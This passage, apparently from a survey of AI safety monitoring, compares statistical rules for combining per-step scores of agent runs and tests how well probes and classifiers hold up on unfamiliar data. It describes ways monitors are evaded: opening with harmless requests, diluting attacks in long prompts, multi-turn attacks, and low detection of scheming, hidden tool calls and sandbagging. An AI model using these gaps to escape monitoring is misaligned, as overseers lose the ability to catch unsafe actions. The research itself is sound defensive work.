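The cumulative sum comes from industrial quality control. It adds up the scores but subtracts a fixed allowance at each step, here 0.25, and never falls below zero:

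$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + s_t - 0.25).$$

The spike raises the sum from 0 to 0.65 at step 4. In the slow rise, the sum also starts to grow at step 4 and passes the threshold at step 7. Without the allowance, the sum would grow in every long task, including safe ones.

Noisy-or is the rule that Opoku and Banahene use by default in ToolChain-CRC:

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - s_t).$$

If each score were the probability that a step is faulty, and the steps were independent, this would be the probability of at least one fault. It is never lower than the highest score and never higher than the sum of the scores. Its weakness is that a long task can get a high score even when every step scores low. A task of 30 steps that each score 0.1 gets 0.958, which is more than the spike. Opoku and Banahene also allow a weighted mean, for developers who consider some steps more important than others.

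For the likelihood ratio, the developer needs to know how often each score occurs in safe and in unsafe tasks. The table above used these made-up frequencies:

| Step score | Share of steps in safe tasks | Share of steps in unsafe tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or lower | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 19% | 38% | 2 |
| 0.7 or higher | 1% | 12% | 12 |

The monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by the ratio for each new score. For the spike, the value reaches 2.93 at step 4 and then falls, while for the slow rise it reaches 2.44 at the end. For tasks of a fixed length, no other rule catches more unsafe tasks at the same false-alarm rate if the frequencies are right and the steps are independent. The other rules don't need frequencies, but each relies on a guess about what unsafe tasks look like.

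### Faults that the final answer hides

A monitor that scores only the last step is using an aggregation rule too, one that gives all earlier steps a weight of zero. Opoku and Banahene show exactly what it misses. Let $A$ be 1 if the system accepts a run, $V$ be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and $U$ be 1 if something went wrong earlier, such as a tool returning a false value. A run fails if either happened, so the failure indicator is $R = V + (1-V)\,U$. Multiplying by $A$ and taking averages gives

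$$\mathbb{E}[A R] = \mathbb{E}[A V] + \mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U].$$

Calibrating on the final answer controls only the first term. Suppose a system accepts 800 of 1,000 runs. In 20 of the accepted runs the answer is visibly wrong, and in another 60 the answer looks fine but is based on the wrong document. Calibration on the final answer would give a risk of 2% (20 of 1,000), while the true risk is 8% (80 of 1,000).

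The identity is simple bookkeeping, and its importance depends on whether the hidden faults do harm. A wrong document that leads to a correct answer may not matter. For agents that act, the second term can include the worst cases, because an agent can delete the wrong files and then write an accurate, polite summary. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so $V$ was 0 for all four.

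Including the right step can matter more than the choice of formula. In Opoku and Banahene's retrieval experiment on public text, calibrating on the retrieval score alone cut the risk after the change to 0.1%, nearly as low as when calibrating on the whole trajectory. However, it interrupted 74% of runs, compared with 68% for the whole trajectory.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

The likelihood ratio has a property that the other five rules lack. In a safe task, the average of the next ratio is exactly 1:

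$$0.80 \times 0.625 + 0.19 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 12 = 1.$$

The running product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. It can rise or fall, but its average stays at 1. An e-process is a process that is never negative and whose average in safe tasks is at most 1, no matter when someone stops to look.

Ville's inequality limits how often such a process can become large. For an e-process $M_t$ and any $\alpha$,

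$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any step } t) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. This works because the gambler's average wealth is still at most one dollar if the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars with probability $q$, those cases alone contribute $20q$ to the average, so $q$ can't exceed 1/20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang, describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. The developer doesn't need a maximum number of steps or a calibration set for the threshold.

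In the slow rise, the evidence falls from 1 to 0.63, 0.39, 0.24 and 0.15 over the first four steps, then doubles four times to reach 2.44, which is far below 20. If the task continued with scores of 0.5, the evidence would keep doubling and pass 20 at step 12. With the spike followed by low scores, the evidence would never reach 20.

These tasks escape detection partly because Ville's threshold has to hold for tasks of any length, which makes it stricter than necessary for short ones. After a fixed number of steps, some safe tasks have crossed the threshold and the rest have not. If we take the evidence at the crossing for the first group and at the last step for the second, its average over all safe tasks is still 1. Suppose the evidence averages 24 at the crossing, because it tends to jump past the threshold of 20, and 0.6 in the tasks that have not crossed. Then $24q + 0.6(1-q) = 1$, and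 the false-alarm rate $q$ is 1.7% instead of 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) proves an exact identity for a finite number of steps and shows that a threshold below $1/\alpha$ can be enough if the identity's terms can be computed.

Early good behaviour also counts in the agent's favour. After 20 low scores, the evidence in the example is about 0.00008, and reaching 20 then takes five high scores in a row instead of the two needed at the start of a task. An attacker could exploit this by opening with harmless requests. The cumulative sum avoids the problem because it never falls below zero, but it is not an e-process, so its threshold has to be set using calibration tasks.

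### Evidence that counts the same thing twice

So far, the example has multiplied the ratios as if steps were independent. Suppose instead that every step of a task has the same score, perhaps because the monitor reacts to the topic of the request. About 19% of safe tasks score in the middle range throughout. Their product doubles at each step, from 2 to 32, and sets off an alarm at step 5. The 1% of safe tasks with high scores set one off at step 2. The monitor flags 20% of safe tasks instead of 5%, because it treats one observation as five.

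The remedy is to compare each score with what the earlier scores would lead one to expect:

$$M_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(s_k \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{k-1})}{p_{\text{safe}}(s_k \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{k-1})} = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}{p_{\text{safe}}(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}.$$

In the example, a middling first score makes a middling second score certain in safe and unsafe tasks alike. The second ratio is therefore 1, and the evidence stays at 2. The general proof takes one line. In a safe task, the average of the next factor, given the scores so far, is

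$$\int p_{\text{safe}}(s \mid \text{history})\,\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(s \mid \text{history})}{p_{\text{safe}}(s \mid \text{history})}\,ds = \int p_{\text{unsafe}}(s \mid \text{history})\,ds = 1.$$

Ville's inequality holds under any dependence between steps, as long as the developer knows both distributions of whole score sequences. No developer knows them, so the ratios have to be estimated. An error in the estimates can push the average factor above 1, and the guarantee then fails.

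The guarantee for Opoku and Banahene's alarm assumes a lot. At each step, the alarm multiplies its running value by $\exp\{\eta_s(R_s - \alpha) - \psi_s\}$, where $R_s$ is the loss at step $s$, $\eta_s$ is the size of the bet and $\psi_s$ is a correction that keeps the average factor at or below 1. The theorem takes a suitable $\psi_s$ as given. The alarm is also meant for use during a run, but the loss depends on an audited label that is normally not available until afterward.

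### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio from recorded tasks and then corrects for errors in the estimate. The monitor is meant to stop agents that are going to give a wrong answer, so "safe" here means successful, and a false alarm means stopping a task that would have succeeded.

They split the calibration tasks in half. On the first half, they train a separate classifier for each step $t$, which estimates the probability $g$ that the task will succeed from all the scores up to that step. If $\pi$ is the overall share of tasks that succeed, Bayes' rule gives the ratio

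$$M_t = \frac{1-g}{g} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, if 60% of tasks succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 20% chance of success, the evidence for failure is $4 \times 1.5 = 6$. The classifier for step $t$ is trained only on tasks that lasted at least $t$ steps, while $\pi$ is estimated from all tasks, so the ratio also includes evidence from the task's length.

The method sets the threshold using the second half of the calibration tasks. It takes the highest $M_t$ in each successful task and applies the high-confidence version of whole-trajectory calibration, rather than using $1/\alpha$ as the threshold. This limits false alarms however poor the estimated ratios are, but better ratios help catch more failures. A ratio computed from the true distributions would have the highest expected logarithm of any e-process in failing tasks, which roughly means that it would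 grow fastest.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three mathematics datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the tool-calling agents by stating a probability of success after each call, and a model trained to check reasoning steps scored Sonnet. These scores were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The main results use 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, with 50 random splits.

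E-valuator kept its false alarms within the limit on all six datasets. The table shows the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Method | Failures caught | Successful tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw score below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Estimated ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 84% | 41% |

The two middle rows use the same statistic, the lowest probability of success at any step, with different thresholds. The calibrated threshold flagged far fewer successful tasks than the limit allowed, probably because of ties, since a language model that writes down probabilities tends to repeat a few round numbers. Some of e-valuator's advantage may therefore come from breaking ties. But choosing at random between the two raw thresholds, so as to flag 31% of successful tasks, would catch only 55% of failures. Unless some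 threshold in between does much better, the scores from earlier steps added information.

The method in the last row uses $1/\alpha$ as the threshold, with a random, lower threshold at the final step. It exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six datasets, probably because the ratios were only estimates. Recalibrating the raw scores as probabilities of success didn't keep false alarms within the limit either. Sadhuka and colleagues show why with an example in which the score is 0.5% for 99% of tasks and 50% for the rest, and both figures are accurate. A monitor that flags every score below 1% would stop about half of all successful tasks, because that many come from the large group with low scores.

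E-valuator also stopped failing tasks sooner. On MATH with a limit of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. It kept 86% of Sonnet's original accuracy there while using 84% of the tokens, and the other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But many of its alarms on MATH came right after the first step, before there was evidence from multiple steps to combine. At that point the score may mostly reflect how hard the problem is.

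A limit of 40% is also far too loose for most safety monitors, which can't interrupt two in five legitimate tasks. The choice of rule may matter more or less at a limit of 1%.

### Betting on simple rules

Estimating a separate ratio for each step takes a lot of data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, reduce each step to a yes or no. Their method searches for a combination of simple conditions, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool call failed", that holds often in failing tasks and rarely in successful ones. Let $X_t$ be 1 when the combination holds at step $t$. The evidence is then

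$$E_t = E_{t-1} \cdot \frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}},$$

where $p$ is a reference rate and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The steps don't have to be independent. It is enough that in a successful task the chance of $X_t = 1$, given everything so far, averages at most $p$.

Chen and colleagues tried this with a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B, learning the rule from 180 tasks and testing it on 120. The reference rate was 0.78 and the bet 0.328, so each "yes" multiplied the evidence by 1.066 and each "no" by 0.768. Even an unbroken run of "yes" takes 73 steps to reach the threshold of 100, which is too slow for an agent that can do harm at step 10.

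The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing tasks and saved 34% of the tokens. It also stopped 3 of the 22 successful tasks, or 13.6%, even though $\alpha$ was 1%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the settings allowed a further 10% of successful tasks to exceed the reference rate, and the full bound adds a term for how much the learned rule depends on the particular training tasks. With only 22 successful tasks, the true rate of stopping successful tasks could be from about 3% to 35%. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the mathematics, but the theorem holds only if future successful tasks are exchangeable with past successful tasks, and future failures with past failures.

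### A single threshold as a competitor

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether more complex methods are necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm when a single step's safety score falls below a fixed threshold, which is equivalent to the maximum rule. They calibrated it on whole sequences, once to control the false-alarm rate on average and once to control it with high confidence. They compared both versions with e-valuator, using either $1/\alpha$ or a calibrated value as e-valuator's threshold.

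The mathematics test used MATH problems attempted by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and by Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. Two other tests covered harmful content. One used Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave, and Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. The other used FineHarm, a set of single replies that a small classifier scored token by token.

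The simple monitors stayed within their limits in every test. E-valuator with $1/\alpha$ exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions, as expected when the ratios are estimated. On MATH, the e-valuators caught somewhat more wrong solutions overall, though the two high-confidence methods were about equal. E-valuator with a calibrated threshold caught the most on the conversations, and the single thresholds caught the most on FineHarm. The single thresholds raised alarms earlier in all the tests; on MATH, they did so after about half the steps.

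The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule for combining them. With FineHarm's classifier, which had trained on data from the same collection, the monitors caught nearly all harmful replies. With Llama Guard, which had no such training, they caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.

Schirmer and colleagues also point out that their monitor can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, and they write that e-valuator can't. Sadhuka and colleagues say e-valuator can, by swapping the two hypotheses. The swapped test would look for evidence that a task is going well, so it would clear tasks instead of flagging them.

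### Why the studies disagree about speed

Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator stops failing tasks earlier than a calibrated threshold does, while Schirmer and colleagues found that it stops them later. Both findings can be right because the two papers measure delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues divide the alarm step by the length of the sequence and average only over the unsafe sequences that a monitor catches. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps in failing tasks. They don't say how they count failures that the monitor misses, but such an average normally includes every step of those tasks.

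Suppose there are ten failing tasks of ten steps each. Monitor A catches four of them at step 4 and misses six. Monitor B catches the same four at step 4 and another four at step 9.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average delay among caught failures | 40% | 65% |
| Average steps, counting missed failures in full | 7.6 | 7.2 |

B is never later than A on any task, but it looks slower on the first measure of delay and faster on the second. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions on MATH in Schirmer and colleagues' test, so this effect probably explains part of the disagreement.

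Sadhuka and colleagues found that a calibrated threshold caught far fewer failures than e-valuator on some datasets, while Schirmer and colleagues found the two roughly equal. The most likely cause is a difference in the scores the studies used. Schirmer and colleagues used a stronger model to check the mathematics, and earlier scores add little if the latest one already takes the whole solution so far into account. Combining several scores helps more when they are weak or coarse. A fair comparison would give both methods the same scores and the same actual false-alarm rate, and report the share of all failures each method had caught by each step.

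Neither study tests what happens when the data change between calibration and use. Sadhuka and colleagues split each dataset at random, and Schirmer and colleagues assume that the calibration data come from the same distribution as the data in use. Both methods set their thresholds from past tasks, so a shift would threaten both. E-valuator also has to learn what scores look like at each step. For steps beyond the longest tasks in its training data, it reuses the last formula it learned, which was not fitted to any data from steps that late.

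Most of the data also concern correctness instead of harm. Sadhuka and colleagues use six datasets, all made up of problems with right and wrong answers, and mention harmful trajectories only as a future application. Schirmer and colleagues' two harm datasets contain conversations and single replies, not tool use by agents. Rules that accumulate evidence suit wrong solutions, which often contain several doubtful steps, but a harmful task may contain only one bad step, or an attacker may have designed every step to look normal.

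### Forecasting unsafe states

All of these rules judge a task by the scores it has received so far. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. A person first defines a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often the agent moves from one state to another in recorded runs, and uses these frequencies to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

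Suppose that when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, it next turns the stove off with probability 0.7, which ends the danger, and leaves the room with probability 0.3. From outside, it returns with probability 0.6 and stays away too long with probability 0.4. Let $a$ be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and $b$ the probability from outside. Then

$$a = 0.7 + 0.3\,b, \qquad b = 0.6\,a,$$

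which gives $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.51$. A monitor that intervenes when the probability falls below 0.7 acts as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, before anything unsafe has happened.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a driving simulator that doesn't use a language model and on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. In the driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms on safe runs and gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning. Warning times varied greatly across the seven situations, and in one the monitor gave only 0.01 seconds. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor flagged every safe run. At 0.5, it flagged 75% of them.

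The household results show a similar trade-off.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs below 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevented more than 80% of completions. Warning the agent in its prompt was a much better compromise because the agent could turn off the stove and continue the task.

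Wang and colleagues based their forecasts on only 30 recorded runs per situation, but their own formulas require at least 185 runs in the driving tests and 530 in the household tests to certify the estimates. Even with enough runs, the certificate would cover only errors in the transition frequencies. If the facts chosen to define a state leave out something important, such as an instruction the agent read ten steps earlier, two situations with very different risks count as the same state.

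*SafetyDrift* applies the same kind of model to agents that handle data, with states based on how much data the agent has seen, how powerful its tools are and whether its actions can be undone. In some kinds of task but not others, it found a sharp threshold after which a violation was almost inevitable. It also found that every unsupervised agent eventually reaches a violation. That result needs careful interpretation because it holds for any finite chain where a violation is the only permanent state and can be reached from every other state, and because real tasks often end before a violation would occur.

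Wang and colleagues use a probability under the model as their threshold, which puts no limit on false alarms. A developer could limit them by calibrating the predicted probability of a violation on whole safe tasks, as with any other score.

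## Tests of probes and other monitors on unfamiliar data

Calibration can limit a monitor's false alarms, but how many unsafe tasks the monitor catches depends on how well its scores separate safe from unsafe examples. Scores that do this well on familiar data often do much worse on other data. Researchers measure this drop by training a monitor on one kind of data and testing it on another. In most of these experiments, the monitor scores single prompts or conversations instead of whole agent tasks.

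### Failures missing from the training data

Outsiders can't easily test a commercial monitor on unfamiliar data, because they don't know what data its developer trained it on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 training conversations labeled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public Anthropic collection, and a language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent. Seven test sets each contain a kind of failure that the training data leave out. When a language model searched a sample of the training data for these failures, it usually reported them in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those reports were mistakes.

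The basic monitor is a text classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Its threshold flags 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. To improve it, the researchers added two detectors of unfamiliar text. The first measures perplexity, which is how surprising the average token is to a model trained on the safe conversations. The second uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the safe training conversations, relative to how much those vary in each direction. The combined score is

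$$S(x) = S_{\text{classifier}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations that each monitor flagged.

| Conversations | Classifier alone | With activation distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
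| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

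Together, the detectors raised average detection of the unfamiliar failures by about eight percentage points, with the largest gains on jailbreaks and scheming. They hardly helped with tools and code, which make up much of an agent's work. With Qwen2.5 models, the best combination of detectors and a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter classifier alone.

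The improvement has a drawback that the 1% false-alarm rate does not reflect. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the monitor with activation distance flagged 98.4% of them. It flagged only 2.7% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about a tool, so it reacted far more to a change of language than to deception. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without reducing average detection. This repair needs few examples, but the developer first has to notice which harmless conversations are missing, and 7.6% is still well above the target.

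Perplexity did badly on deception about tools because only a few tokens in those conversations were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted their effect.

### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues encountered much more severe dilution at Google DeepMind. They trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. They then hid requests for help with attacks in large amounts of code, creating prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They set every probe's threshold using short prompts and kept it for the long ones.

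A simple probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 3 and each harmless token scores −1, the request alone averages 3. When 900,000 harmless tokens surround the request, the average over the whole input is −0.9996, practically the same as for harmless code.

An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that matter most. If $y_j$ is the processed activation of token $j$, a single attention head computes

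$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}},$$

where training determines both $q$, which sets each token's weight, and $v$, which sets its score. But the weights still have to add up to 1. Even if each of the 100 harmful tokens has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, together they get only 10% of the total weight.

Taking the highest score instead avoids dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to set off a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues compute attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and take the highest one.

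| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, highest token per head | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
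| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Probes with ten-token windows did almost as well on long prompts as probes trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs. It independently found designs that take the highest score for each head.

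Attacks spread over several turns remained hard to detect, even though the probes had trained on examples of them. The probe with ten-token windows missed 26% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The rates in the last column are rough, since they appear to come from only 61 conversations.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a probe as a first filter for Flash gives a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, Flash can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because those cases are never passed to it. This research informed the design of the probes for cyberattack requests that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The experiments cover only user inputs, so they don't test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through the model's own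 work.

### Conversations where much is at stake

Averaging over tokens can also work better than taking the highest score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The six test datasets included medical records, mental health posts, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The attention probe and two other probes that took every token into account did best, with average AUROCs above 0.91 for the leading designs. Probes that used the highest token score or the highest-scoring window of tokens were less reliable, and a probe that used only the last token did consistently badly.

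The difference from the Gemini results probably comes from where the evidence is. A harmful request may take up a tiny part of a long prompt, while the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. A developer monitoring an agent may need both kinds of pooling.

Despite the high AUROCs, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the best language model monitor caught only 55%. The researchers therefore recommend probes as a first filter. Real conversations may be harder to classify, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned how GPT-4o applies the "high-stakes" label, although people who checked its labels mostly agreed with them.

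Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the test domains improved the probes substantially, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probes made some crude mistakes on handwritten tests. The attention probe rated a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A request for advice on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

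### Nine tests of reading a model's reasoning

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared simple trained classifiers with GPT-5.2, which read the same reasoning and followed instructions. The trained classifiers included several kinds of probe and a text classifier based on word frequencies. Each of the nine tasks was to predict a fact about a model that its written reasoning may not reveal. They tuned thresholds on validation data and didn't change them for the tests on unfamiliar data. They scored seven of the tasks by multiplying the share of positive cases that a method flagged by the share of negative cases that it didn't flag. A coin flip scores 0.25, and a monitor that always answers yes scores 0.

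The trained classifiers did better on six of the nine tasks. The clearest case was predicting whether Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, was about to stop reasoning. The researchers let the model continue 50 times from the same point and kept only the points where at least 45 of the continuations agreed. They also balanced the examples by length, since longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end. Probes trained on subjects other than mathematics had AUROCs above 0.90 on mathematical puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, and one version answered yes every time. The researchers tried only this model and a few prompts, so a stronger model or better instructions might do well.

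The trained classifiers also failed on other tasks. One task was to tell whether a model had changed its moral judgement to agree with the user. A linear probe scored 0.81 on familiar cases and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83, but both fell to about chance when the question was whether a comment was sarcastic. Their AUROCs fell less, so much of the loss came from thresholds that didn't suit the new data. On a harder task about a model's confidence in its answers, an attention probe had an AUROC of 0.6 on unfamiliar data but scored near zero at its fixed threshold.

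Prompted monitors also did worse on new subjects. In one test, the user mentioned a Stanford professor's answer, and the monitors had to judge whether the model had deferred to the professor or had reached the same answer independently. GPT-5.2, prompted without examples, fell from 0.77 on mostly scientific and medical questions to 0.46 on questions about everyday physics. The word-frequency classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40, while an attention probe scored 0.67 on the new questions. Probes did better overall in these comparisons, but not consistently enough to predict which monitor will do best on a new task.

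### Choosing tokens, layers and training data

A probe's developer has to choose which activations it reads. The last token did badly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests but can work well in other settings. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), Sim and Park read only the last token before the model begins its reply and reached an average AUROC of 0.955 on familiar safety benchmarks. For an agent, the end of each tool call or reasoning step is a natural place to take a reading.

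The best layer to probe is hard to predict. McKenzie and colleagues compared several layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation and chose the 31st of 80, and Kramár and colleagues also used a layer from the middle of their model. Reading several layers seems to help most when the data differ from the training data. In Sim and Park's tests, combining layers raised the average AUROC from 0.941 to 0.955 on familiar benchmarks and from 0.842 to 0.898 on benchmarks missing from training. Nearly all of this performance came from how far each layer's activations lay on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary, and changes from one layer to the next added little.

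A probe's design affects its test error more than its random starting point does. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points. Choosing the run with the best validation result typically reduced the test error by 0.003, while replacing the simple averaging probe with the best design reduced it by about 0.039.

More varied training data help monitors catch some new kinds of failure, but not all. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested this by adding failures from MOOD's test sets to the training data. For each kind of failure, they trained one classifier on the other six kinds together. They compared it with six separate classifiers, each trained on one of those six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single classifier did much better on hidden tool calls and scheming but about the same on most other failures.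 The comparison may understate the value of variety, because the six classifiers each had a 1% false-alarm rate and together could flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

Training on many subjects may matter more than training on the subject being tested. In Ivanova and colleagues' task about the end of reasoning, two of the trained classifiers did better on mathematical puzzles when they were trained on a diverse set without mathematics than when they were trained on mathematical puzzles.

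Researchers often train deception probes on replies to contrasting instructions, one asking for honesty and the other for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. The best probe for general use improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure depends on choosing probes after seeing the results. Synthetic tests suggest that a developer who knew the type of deception in advance could achieve similar gains, but developers don't have this knowledge about unforeseen failures.

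### Restricting a probe to stable directions

A probe can learn features that distinguish safe from unsafe examples only in its training data, such as the style of a particular dataset. Several researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting which directions in the activations a probe may use.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds of deception. They described the activations by 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. Using labels from the new data, they found 8 to 15 components on which a probe trained only on role-play worked nearly as well as one trained on the new data. These were not the components that mattered most to the original probe.

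A developer facing unfamiliar data doesn't have those labels. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 best-rated components. On reports by a simulated insider trader, this raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881, close to the 0.929 possible with labels. On sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, although 0.832 was possible. The method helped least on the data that differed most from the training data. All the results come from one small model and one training set.

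In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character, found the three main directions of variation among the characters, and trained probes using only those directions. These probes transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes did badly. They did worse for some pairs where ordinary probes already did well, and sometimes when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

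In the same study, the datasets for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Persona directions narrowed this gap, but the test sets contained only 22 to 201 examples each, and the researchers tried only two models, the larger with 8 billion parameters.

Sim and Park compared an optimised boundary with a simpler method based on class averages. At each layer, the simpler method computes the average activation $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ of safe prompts and the average $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$ of unsafe ones. For a new prompt with activation $h$, the margin is

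$$m(h) = \lVert h-\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert - \lVert h-\mu_{\text{safe}}\rVert,$$

which is positive if the prompt is closer to the safe average. An optimised boundary can exploit any direction that helps on the training data, while the averages leave much less room for that.

| Test | Class averages | Optimised boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar benchmarks, AUROC | 0.883 | 0.950 |
| Each of seven benchmarks held out, mean AUROC | 0.874 | 0.882 |
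| Each of the three hardest held out, mean AUROC | 0.837 | 0.825 |
| Same three, detection at 5% false alarms | 37.5% | 33.8% |

Class averages performed worse than the optimised boundary on familiar data and only slightly better on the hardest new benchmarks. When Sim and Park held out ToxicChat, a related method based on class averages scored 0.877 and the optimised boundary scored 0.799, but on DoNotAnswer the boundary scored higher, at 0.933 to 0.868. In the hardest tests, even the better method missed more than 60% of unsafe prompts while flagging 5% of safe ones.

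### Probes that read partial reasoning

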